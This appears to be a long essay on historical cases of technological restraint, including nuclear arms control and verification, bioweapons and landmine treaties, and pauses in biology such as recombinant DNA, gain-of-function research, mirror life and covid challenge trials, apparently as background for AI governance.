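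British intelligence had concluded by the end of 1943 that German atomic work was making no progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, replied in January 1944 that he couldn't accept this as final while any doubt remained. The doubt mostly ended that November, eight months before the first American test, when a mission following the Allied armies captured documents in Strasbourg. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes the mission's scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, who called them "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapons.

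Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, left on Christmas Eve 1944 because the reason he had joined no longer existed. Few of his colleagues seem to have considered leaving. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls that the most common reason they gave him for staying was curiosity about whether the theory would work. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, or feared for their careers. He says most scientists were content to let others decide how their work was used. This is one man's recollection from forty years later, and he had reason to think well of his own choice, but his account fits what happened. The project's purpose shifted gradually from deterring Germany to attacking Japan, and nobody in charge stopped to ask whether to continue.

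The "missile gap" followed a similar course. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. The United States learned in 1961 that it was ahead, but it kept building and had 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967. Fear of a rival can therefore start a programme that continues after the fear has gone, because by then the programme has staff, factories and new uses.

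### The Baruch Plan

After Hiroshima, the American government seriously considered giving up its monopoly on nuclear weapons. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, endorsed a plan written largely by Oppenheimer. The plan assumed that inspectors alone could never keep countries from diverting civilian nuclear material to bombs. An international authority would therefore own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. It would spread the plants among several countries so that no country would have all of them if the system collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages.

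The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations in June. He added swift punishment for violators, which no country could veto in the Security Council. He also wanted a survey of Soviet uranium as an early step, before the United States gave up anything comparable. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, objected that the Soviet Union held only two cards, its uranium and the state of its research, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to play. Five days after Baruch's presentation, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which countries would destroy all atomic bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect and arrange the checks afterwards. Only the United States had any bombs, so it would have had to disarm first.

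Neither side changed its position. In the final vote on 31 December, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission supported Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and their abstentions ended the plan. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* describes the preceding months as a debate in name only.

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) concludes that better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan. Stalin was committed to building a bomb and wouldn't tolerate foreign inspectors. Many American officials saw the bomb as their best protection against the Soviet army in Europe, and few worried about an arms race, because they expected to stay ahead. Groves compared Soviet and American industry to an oxcart and an automobile. Even so, the United States officially proposed to give up the most powerful weapon in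 the world while it was the only country that had it, which few people would have predicted in 1944.

The American arsenal grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949, and the two superpowers had more than 10,000 by 1959. We cannot know whether the United States would have kept its side of the bargain, because the plan never reached the stage that required it to do so.

### The hydrogen bomb

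The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949. According to the historian Houghton, American experts had agreed that the earliest probable date was 1953. After overestimating Germany, they had underestimated the Soviet Union. The physicist Edward Teller and others wanted to respond with a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, or "Super".

The government's scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), met that October under Oppenheimer, and all eight members present opposed the crash programme. They expected the Super to release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as an atomic bomb and to devastate 20 to 100 times the area. The area grows roughly as energy to the power 2/3, so a thousand atomic bombs would devastate about ten times the area of one Super with the same total energy. The Super's main advantage was that one aircraft could destroy a whole city and its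 surroundings, and the committee thought this would make it a weapon for exterminating civilians.

The advisers opposed the Super even though they gave it a better than even chance of working within five years. Six of them wanted the United States to promise never to build it. They argued that building it wouldn't deter the Soviet Union from doing the same, and that if the Soviet Union used one, America's stock of atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation. Fermi and his fellow physicist Isidor Rabi wanted to make the promise conditional on a similar one from other countries. Checking that those countries kept their promise would have needed no inspectors, because instruments could probably detect a test from abroad.

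In the same report, the committee recommended producing more material for atomic bombs and developing small ones for the battlefield. Its members were willing to give up the Super partly because they had atomic bombs as a substitute.

The Atomic Energy Commission, which had asked for the advice, told President Truman in a memorandum that it couldn't settle the question itself (State Department, *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*). On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue, citing his responsibility as commander-in-chief (quoted in Nuclear Museum, *Hydrogen Bomb*, 2014). The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable one in November 1955.

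The physicist Herbert York, in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, later judged that the advisers had been basically correct. Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet bomb, doubted that the Soviets would have returned American restraint. He wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have seen it as a trick or a sign of weakness. Nobody made the offer that Fermi and Rabi suggested, so both judgements are guesses. Opposing the bomb contributed to Oppenheimer's loss of his security clearance. At his 1954 hearing, lawyers made him admit that he had opposed the whole programme and not just a crash effort, as Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* shows.

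### Why states refuse inspectors

Rivals rarely agree to limit their weapons, even though an arms race wastes money for a state that keeps up and limits could often leave both sides better off. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat, but *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) finds this incomplete, because a state that wanted a deal could let inspectors look anywhere. A state may refuse such inspections because they would also show its rival where to attack.

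In their model, one state promises not to arm and the other monitors it. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, the promise is believable if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that a short secret effort produces the weapon, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the other state can offer for compliance, G is what the cheat would gain from the new weapon, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward a cheat can expect to lose.

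Suppose S is 20, G is 100 and k is 1. If a secret effort has a 10% chance of success in each period, monitoring must catch at least 39% of attempts. For a weapon that is quicker to build, with a 20% chance, monitoring must catch 94%. Suppose also that inspections that catch more than 60% of attempts would reveal so much about the inspected country's defences that its rival would rather attack than keep the deal. The two states can then limit the slower weapon but not the quicker one, even though both states would benefit from limiting either weapon.

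In the model, a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed only whether a state was cheating, however strong the temptation to cheat. Mistrust alone therefore can't explain why arms control fails.

Coe and Vaynman test this on several negotiations. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in shipyards that spies could watch. They couldn't agree on aircraft or armies, because civilian factories could switch to making bombers and conscripts could become soldiers. Inspections might have helped, but Britain refused them. Its ministers feared that inspectors would discover how few weapons Britain had, and that France would then stop trusting Britain's promise to protect it.

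Technology could make arms limits easier to verify. A proposed freeze on nuclear forces failed in 1964, but the superpowers limited their missiles in 1972, once satellites could count launch silos. In the 1980s the United States proposed letting inspectors visit any missile site at any time, but both governments balked. They settled on regular inspections of a narrower set of sites, and the Americans devised a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. The resulting INF Treaty of 1987 eliminated a whole class of land-based missiles.

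Iraq shows what can happen when no such compromise exists. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of his security service. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and was trying to help overthrow him, so he had reason to fear inspectors. American officials took his obstruction as proof that he was hiding weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

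The arms races that Coe and Vaynman study account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. Inspection problems may not have caused all of that spending, since other obstacles might have prevented agreement anyway. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025) argues that the real obstacle is conflicting aims, because Russia and China want to overturn the order that the United States wants to preserve. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* likewise argues that both sides must be willing to bargain before verification matters. The Baruch Plan fits all of these views, because Stalin wanted his own bomb and feared inspectors. The missile treaties are harder for Trachtenberg to explain, because the superpowers' aims conflicted then too.

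Weapons that resemble civilian products are especially hard to limit, because inspectors must check more places to tell the two apart. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) adds that states don't want to restrict valuable civilian uses. A neutral body could do the inspections and report only whether a state is complying, but both states would have to trust it to keep spies out.

### Countries that gave up nuclear weapons

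In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. Maas, writing in Verfassungsblog, counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes. If those include all nine of today's nuclear-armed countries, about three-quarters of the programmes (22 to 29) ended without a lasting arsenal. This proportion somewhat overstates restraint, because the count includes governments that only considered a bomb, and they gave up less than those that had started building one.

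The table gives some of the clearer cases. The reasons are historians' best judgements, and most governments had several.

| Country | What it gave up | Likely main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | A weapons programme, in the 1960s | Cost, opposition at home and doubts about the bomb's military use |
| South Korea | A secret programme, in the 1970s | American threats to withdraw support |
| Taiwan | A secret programme, in 1988 | American pressure after a scientist defected |
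| Argentina and Brazil | Competing programmes, around 1990 | Civilian rule and an easing of their rivalry |
| South Africa | Six finished bombs, by 1991 | Fewer threats abroad and a wish to end its isolation |
| Libya | A programme based on smuggled equipment, in 2003 | Sanctions and fear of attack |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, tried to make such decisions general and permanent. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted it, since neither gained from more countries having nuclear weapons. Five countries could keep their weapons and promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members promised not to acquire any, and received access to civilian nuclear technology. India refused to join because it considered these terms unfair. According to one explanation reported in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), the treaty succeeded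 where Baruch's plan had failed because the superpowers could by then destroy each other and neither was trying to lock in a monopoly.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that members don't divert nuclear material to weapons. At first they looked mainly at sites that governments had declared, and Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while it was a member in good standing. The agency later gained wider powers in countries that agreed to them.

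Sceptics say that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did little and that American power did more to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that most American allies went without the bomb because they expected the United States to defend them, while North Korea and Pakistan built one anyway. It counts four new nuclear states since the treaty was ratified, but three is more accurate, because Israel probably had a bomb before the treaty opened for signature in 1968. The other three are India and Pakistan, which never joined, and North Korea, which joined, cheated, and announced its withdrawal in 2003.

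American power, rather than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, largely explains why South Korea and Taiwan went without nuclear weapons, and probably why West Germany and Japan did. It doesn't explain why Sweden, Argentina, Brazil and South Africa chose to go without them, since they couldn't count on American protection. The treaty also helped the United States use its power, because inspections gave it evidence to act on. And a country could give up the bomb more easily if its neighbours had made the same promise. Nobody can measure the treaty's separate effect, because the governments that most wanted a bomb tended not to sign.

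Promises of protection can also lose their value. Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in the 1990s in return for security assurances, and Russia later invaded it. Ukraine never had full control of those weapons, but other governments may still conclude that giving them up was a mistake. According to Free Beacon, an overwhelming majority of South Koreans now want their country to have nuclear weapons.

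### Biological weapons

The United States had a large biological weapons programme by the 1960s. The armed forces wanted to keep it, and trials at sea had shown that aircraft could spread infectious agents over very wide areas. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, lobbied the White House to end the programme. Public anger grew after an army nerve gas test in 1968 apparently killed thousands of sheep in Utah. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, and his government destroyed the stockpile over the next few years.

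Joy stressed the risk that enemies would copy American biological weapons, but the United States also had less need of them than almost any other country. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the attacker's own troops, and the United States could already deter attacks with its thousands of nuclear weapons. So Nixon gave up weapons that would probably have worked but added little to the American arsenal.

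The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, banned developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. It included no inspections, but a country that suspected another could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. Around 1973 it created Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that helped develop weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but couldn't prove it until scientists from the programme defected and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

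Former Soviet scientists have said that their superiors assumed the Americans were cheating too. Nixon really had renounced biological weapons, but he couldn't prove it without inspections. The Soviet violation shows that a treaty without checks won't stop a government that wants to cheat, and that a very large programme can stay hidden for years if it looks like civilian medicine. But the United States kept its promise and suffered no obvious military harm, because it still had its nuclear weapons.

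Negotiators spent years on a system of inspections to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected it in 2001. American officials said the inspections wouldn't catch cheats and would expose defence secrets and drug companies' confidential work. Coe and Vaynman describe almost exactly this problem.

### Blinding lasers and landmines

By 1995 both the United States and China had developed portable lasers that could damage soldiers' eyes. The International Committee of the Red Cross and several governments, led by Sweden, wanted to ban them before any army used them. That October, states agreed to prohibit lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. The United States cancelled one of its laser weapons that month. The ban has no inspections, but there has been no confirmed case of an army using such a laser as a weapon since.

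The ban on blinding laser weapons is a clear example of states stopping a workable weapon in advance, but they gave up very little. Armies can still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and disable sensors, and they have many other ways to put a soldier out of action. A state that cheated would gain little, so the ban could last without inspectors.

Landmines were cheap, and armies had relied on them for decades. Campaigners and a group of governments led by Canada objected that mines keep killing civilians long after a war ends. The Ottawa Treaty of 1997 banned mines designed to kill or injure people, and its members destroyed more than 50 million. Members mostly report on their own compliance, and the United States, Russia and China never joined.

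In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they would leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Their governments said that they might need mines against an invasion. They had accepted the ban when an attack seemed unlikely, and mines became more valuable to them when Russia invaded Ukraine. Most other members have stayed, but few of them face a comparable threat.

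### The end of New START

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. The two countries exchanged data and inspected each other's bases. They extended the treaty in 2021, to the relief of arms control supporters (Egel and Vaynman, 2021, *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*).

In 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia suspended its part in New START's transparency measures. Inspections under the treaty had already stopped because of the covid-19 pandemic. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty had ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of building a banned missile. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists two other abandoned agreements, one on reconnaissance flights and one on conventional forces in Europe.

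New START, which limited American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026 with no replacement ready. Both countries have far fewer warheads than in the 1980s, and the treaty's expiry doesn't oblige either of them to build more. But each has stored warheads that it could load onto existing missiles, and neither has a right to inspect the other's bases to check whether it is doing so.

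## Case studies: biology and medicine

Biologists have several times held back promising work because they feared an accident or thought the work was wrong. They had no enemy in mind, unlike the physicists who kept fission papers out of print in 1940 to help their side in the war. Medical regulators have held back promising work for the same reasons as the biologists, and many people may have died as a result.

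### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other biologists worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg put the experiment off. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer found an easy way to move genes from one organism to another, so many laboratories would soon be able to do what Berg had postponed.

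In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on experiments that gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, the ability to make toxins, or DNA from animal viruses. The request had no legal force, but as far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied.

In February 1975, about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should replace the moratorium. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. Physical containment ranged from an ordinary bench to a sealed laboratory with airlocks. Biological containment meant using bacteria so weakened that they would die outside the laboratory. A few experiments, such as those with DNA from the most dangerous pathogens, remained off limits.

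The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this scheme into detailed guidelines in June 1976. Scientists who ignored them could lose their grants. NIH relaxed the rules substantially from 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed few special precautions. The feared accidents hadn't happened, and tests were reassuring. In one, scientists put the DNA of a mouse virus into *E. coli* and found that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself.

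The strict moratorium lasted seven months, and the guidelines delayed some experiments for a few more years. Bacteria were producing human insulin by 1978, and patients could buy it from 1982, so the restrictions probably did little harm to medicine. The scientists also had a selfish reason to regulate themselves, because without Asilomar, politicians might have imposed something harsher. Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped some of Harvard's work for several months in 1976, and Congress considered several bills the next year but passed none.

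The pause was still restraint, because Berg and his colleagues delayed work that could have made their careers. But they always meant to resume, so Asilomar is evidence that competing scientists can pause while they investigate a danger, not that they would give up a field for good. The later relaxation of the guidelines doesn't show that the pause was a mistake, since nobody knew in 1974 how the tests would turn out. The guidelines stayed in place long after the fear had faded. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a draft policy that would cover all biohazards and cut red tape for low-risk research.

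### Human cloning

Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, was born in Scotland in 1996. Within a few years, dozens of countries had banned human reproductive cloning, the use of the technique to produce a baby. The United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning in 2005. The United States never passed a federal ban, though several states passed their own. A company linked to a religious sect announced a cloned baby in 2002 but offered no proof, and there has been no confirmed case since.

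Part of the explanation is that cloning works badly. Dolly was the only lamb to come from 277 attempts. When Chinese scientists cloned macaque monkeys in 2018, they implanted 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers and got two healthy babies. A clinic with that success rate would need dozens of women willing to risk miscarriages and sick newborns.

People also had little reason to want human cloning. Nearly everyone who wants a child can have one by other means, including donated eggs or sperm, and a clone of a dead child would be a different person. Companies do clone dogs for around $50,000, so some people will pay for cloning where it is legal and failures do less harm. As Barnett and colleagues say, the ban on human cloning has therefore held when there was little temptation to break it.

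### Heritable genome editing

Editing the genes of an embryo changes every cell of the resulting person, including the eggs or sperm that pass the change on. The gene-editing tool CRISPR made this fairly cheap after 2012. In December 2015, the organisers of an international summit called clinical use irresponsible until the safety questions were settled and society broadly agreed. That same month, Congress barred the US drug regulator, the FDA, from considering applications for trials involving edited embryos. The bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that 75 of the 96 countries with a relevant policy prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

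In November 2018, He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. A third child followed in 2019. The children's fathers had HIV, but clinics could already prevent infection by washing the sperm, so the edits exposed the girls to unknown risks for almost no medical gain. Several American scientists had known of his plans. Some told him not to proceed, but none raised the alarm publicly.

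Scientists almost unanimously condemned He Jiankui after he announced the first births from gene-edited embryos in 2018. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practising medicine illegally, and China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime. Nobody announced another such birth in the seven years after his announcement. The norm against it therefore looks stronger than it did in 2018, although anyone who did imitate him would now have good reason to keep quiet.

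The medical temptation is small, because parents can usually have embryos tested and choose a healthy one. If both parents carry one copy of a recessive disease gene, each embryo has a one-in-four chance of inheriting the disease. With five embryos, the chance that at least one escapes it is

1 − (1/4)⁵ ≈ 99.9%.

Embryo editing is the only way to have a healthy, genetically related child in rare cases, such as when both parents have the same recessive disease and every embryo would inherit it. The temptation to edit would be much greater if it could reliably make children healthier or cleverer than their parents, because embryo testing would no longer be a good substitute.

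Some investors are betting on a larger market. By late 2025 at least three American startups, Preventive, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio, were working on embryo editing. Preventive had raised about $30 million from backers including Sam Altman, and said it would do only laboratory research until the method proved safe. In May 2025 three associations of gene and cell therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium. They had a commercial reason as well as an ethical one, because their members make treatments for people already born, and a scandal over edited babies could damage that business.

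### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States and Japan, altered bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets. They wanted to know whether the virus could evolve to cause a human pandemic. Critics said a strain that escaped from a laboratory could start one. Flu researchers voluntarily paused this "gain-of-function" work in January 2012 and resumed it about a year later.

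The next pause came in October 2014, when, after a string of accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding experiments that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause halted 21 projects, but NIH later let 10 of them continue. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017 and added an extra review for grants that proposed making viruses more harmful or contagious, as The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017) reported. Few projects went through that review. Suspicion that covid-19 had come from a laboratory in Wuhan turned the subject into a political fight.

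A stricter review system was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and demanded a new policy within 120 days. In June, NIH said it would terminate such projects in countries of concern or with poor oversight and suspend the rest, according to the University of Maine's guidance to its researchers. The new policy took 441 days, and until then the suspension, which officials had presented as temporary, had the effect of a ban.

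The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for an experiment with a biological agent if it has a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making the agent spread more easily or resist vaccines, and the result could seriously harm society. An independent body is to review borderline projects. Researchers must classify their own work in writing, and they and their institutions can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years for a violation. The policy allows designing a dangerous organism purely on a computer, unless the work involves a foreign entity of concern. It doesn't forbid privately funded experiments, but institutions that take federal money have to report them.

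Opinions of the policy differ even among people who wanted tighter rules. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson, a longtime critic of the bird flu experiments, praised the policy for recognising that no list can anticipate every danger. The American Society for Microbiology said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should invest in safer laboratories rather than risk prohibiting research that helps to detect and treat disease. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that some supporters of regulation fear vague wording will make it harder to tell which studies the government will fund.

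Vague wording matters more when the penalties are one-sided. A virologist who wrongly decides that an experiment is harmless could lose five years of funding, while one who drops a harmless experiment faces no penalty. Many will probably avoid any experiment that comes close to being restricted. Officials have already extended their caution to work that doesn't alter viruses. In October 2026, NIH revived a network that studies emerging diseases but banned its members from hunting for new viruses in wildlife. SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026) reports that researchers said the ban was at odds with the network's purpose.

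The suspension remains in force until agencies issue their guidance and set up the reviews. The policy gave them until mid-October to set up the review body and until mid-November to issue guidance to institutions. Universities have until January 2027 to create their own review panels. The record since 2014 shows that a government can stop most of a small, expensive field almost immediately by withholding money, and can reverse that decision just as quickly. Nobody has shown how much the country gained or lost from either decision, because nobody can observe a pandemic that didn't start or a vaccine that wasn't developed.

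### Mirror life

Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life uses almost entirely left-handed proteins and right-handed DNA. Chemists can make the reversed molecules, and some biologists hoped eventually to build a whole bacterium from them.

In December 2024, 38 scientists from ten countries warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should make mirror bacteria. Immune systems recognise germs largely by shape, and so do the viruses and predators that keep natural bacteria in check. A mirror bacterium might evade all of them and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. Chemistry World's *Pause work on ‘mirror life’, recommends panel of international experts* reported that the group saw few benefits to offset this risk, because chemists could make useful mirror molecules in other ways.

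The warning was unusual because some of the signatories had themselves worked towards mirror life. One of them, Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, abandoned the project. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, the signatories don't believe that anyone is now trying to create mirror bacteria, and several American funders have said they won't pay for it. But WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) says that scientists have begun early work towards mirror bacteria. Both can be right, since a laboratory that makes mirror enzymes for medicine also produces parts that a mirror cell would need.

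Governments and international bodies followed within two years (The Straits Times, *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*). The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers called the risks "extraordinarily high" in March 2026, and UNESCO's bioethics committee asked for a global moratorium. The US policy of July 2026 classifies creating mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, so federal money can't fund it. No binding global ban exists, and most of these measures don't cover privately funded work. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the United States start on legislation and treaties now because they take so long, and treat medical countermeasures only as a limited fallback.

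The scientists have given up little so far by renouncing mirror bacteria, which have few uses and which nobody could build in 2024. The signatories thought building one was at least a decade away. *Biological risk from the mirror world*, a forum post from the time, put it decades away at the current pace, because the field was small and poorly funded. Ting Zhu, a biochemist in Hangzhou who builds mirror-image systems, supported caution but didn't expect anyone to make a complete mirror bacterium in the foreseeable future.

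It is harder to decide how far short of a mirror cell to stop. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the biochemist Andrew Ellington suggested that the red line might be a mirror ribosome, which would assemble mirror proteins. But a mirror ribosome could also produce drugs that last longer in the body, and forbidding it would mean giving up that benefit. Participants disagreed about how dangerous mirror cells would be, how hard it would be to get from a mirror ribosome to a living cell, and whether it was too early to propose safeguards. Direct evidence is hard to get because the most informative experiment would be to make the organism. The time left to decide may also be shrinking. In 2026 researchers at Minnesota assembled an artificial cell of normal handedness that could copy its genome and divide for a few generations, and Amodei has argued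 that powerful AI could considerably shorten the path to a mirror bacterium.

### Challenge trials for covid-19 vaccines

In an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers vaccinate thousands of people and wait for some of them to catch the disease. In a human challenge trial, they deliberately infect a smaller number of vaccinated volunteers, which can give an answer in two months. More than 38,000 people offered to take part in such trials for covid-19, but the first one didn't infect anyone until March 2021, after regulators had approved several vaccines. Rohrig and Eyal's *A new day for human challenge trials?* describes this trial, which exposed 36 healthy volunteers aged 18 to 30 to the virus but didn't test a vaccine.

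AI Impacts' *Vaccine challenge trials* (2023) estimates that challenge trials might have saved two of the four months that the final ordinary trials took. Over 25 months, the pandemic cost the United States $10–22 trillion and killed 1.1–1.4 million people there, which averages to $0.8–1.8 trillion and 90,000–110,000 deaths every two months. A different method, which compares monthly deaths before and after vaccination began, suggests that the two months would have saved only about 20,000 American lives. AI Impacts multiplies the American figures by six to cover the world, which gives a range of 120,000 to 660,000 lives. Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites another study, which put the possible gain at one to eight months and 720,000 to 5.76 million years of life.

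The two months are doubtful. AI Impacts assumes scientists could have finished preparing by July 2020, but also says preparation normally takes 12–18 months and at least 8. Scientists have to manufacture the virus to medical standards and find a dose that causes mild illness. If they had started in January 2020, when Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, they would have been ready in September at the earliest and had results in November. Pfizer and Moderna announced the results of their ordinary trials that month. Regulators also wanted about two months of safety data from thousands of people, which a small challenge trial couldn't supply.

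A challenge trial could therefore have saved much time only if scientists had prepared for one before the pandemic or skipped some of the precautions. AI Impacts describes a version in which volunteers would simply have spent time with sick people from March 2020. This might have saved six months, but AI Impacts calls it very speculative. Even then, factories might not have been able to make the doses sooner.

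AI Impacts blames the delay largely on institutional review boards, the ethics committees that approve research on people. Congress created the American system in 1974, after scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which doctors left Black men's syphilis untreated. Boards have good reason to refuse a trial even when its expected benefit is enormous. A board can expect public disgrace if a volunteer dies in a trial it approved, and it gets little credit for successes. If it blocks a trial that would have saved thousands, nobody can name the people who died, and the board doesn't have to justify its decision.

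A rough calculation shows that Covid-19 challenge trials, in which volunteers are deliberately infected to test a vaccine, could have saved far more lives than they risked. Covid-19 killed about 1 in 10,000 infected people in their twenties, so infecting 100 of them would have caused 0.01 deaths on average. At AI Impacts' lower figure of 10,000 American lives a month, a vaccine that arrived a day sooner would have saved about 330. If a trial had even a 10% chance of gaining one day, its expected benefit was 33 lives, more than 3,000 times the expected loss. The volunteers would also have consented to the risk, unlike people who caught the disease while waiting for a vaccine. A review of challenge trials, summarised in Reason's *It's OK To Let People Take Risks for Medical Science*, found serious adverse events in 0.2% of volunteers and no deaths.

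Opponents of human challenge trials had reasonable arguments. In 2020 doctors had no reliable treatment to give a volunteer who became very ill, and a trial in healthy young people provides little evidence about protection for the old, who were most likely to die. One death might have made the public distrust the vaccine. An expert quoted in *United Kingdom Begins First COVID-19 Human Challenge Study* preferred large ordinary trials because they measure safety and effectiveness together.

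In Britain, the lack of a willing ethics committee can't explain most of the delay in starting covid-19 challenge studies. A special committee was ready to review them in July 2020, eight months before researchers infected the first volunteer, according to a member's account in Medical Xpress (2023). Ethics boards may still have contributed to the delay by keeping earlier challenge trials so rare that few people had the facilities and experience to start one quickly. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, suspects this but isn't sure.

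Without this restraint, an earlier vaccine would probably have saved lives, though perhaps far fewer than AI Impacts estimates if everything else about 2020 had stayed the same. It is less clear how strong the temptation was. AI Impacts thinks Pfizer or Moderna could have earned billions more by selling a vaccine two months earlier. Korzekwa doubts it, because demand wasn't changing quickly and the companies could have made most of those sales later. Most of the benefit of an earlier vaccine would have gone to the public.

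### Who held control

The cases differ in how many people could have done the work and in who could stop them.

| Case | Who could do the work | Who could stop them | What people gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | A growing number of university laboratories | Colleagues, then NIH as funder | Months to a few years |
| Human cloning | Skilled fertility and embryo laboratories | Governments, by law | Little |
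| Heritable editing | Many fertility clinics with a geneticist's help | Governments, by law | Little so far |
| Dangerous pathogens | A small number of secure laboratories | Government funders | Disputed |
| Mirror life | Nobody yet, and a few laboratories later | Colleagues and funders | Little so far |
| Covid-19 challenge trials | Drug companies and trial centres | Ethics boards and drug regulators | Possibly many lives |

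A norm is harder to maintain when more laboratories are able to break it, because all of them have to follow it. If each laboratory has a 1% chance of breaking a norm in a given year, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one of ten does so is about 10%. With a thousand laboratories it is practically certain. Mirror life is close to the ten-laboratory case, and embryo editing may be approaching the thousand-laboratory case. He Jiankui needed only a small team, standard equipment and a few willing couples to edit embryos.

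The standing of the people who ask for restraint matters too. Korzekwa observes that prestigious individuals can sway a small scientific community, and that the public and politicians usually defer to what they see as its official view. Berg was a leader in his field, and two Nobel laureates signed the mirror-life warning. Leo Szilard lacked that standing when he asked physicists to keep fission secret in 1939.

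Colleagues can also be more persuasive when they give up what they ask others to give up. The scientists who signed the 1974 letter postponed their own experiments, so nobody could accuse them of holding back a rival. The American scientists who disapproved of He Jiankui's plans had no agreed place to report them, and he shared no project with them that he risked losing.

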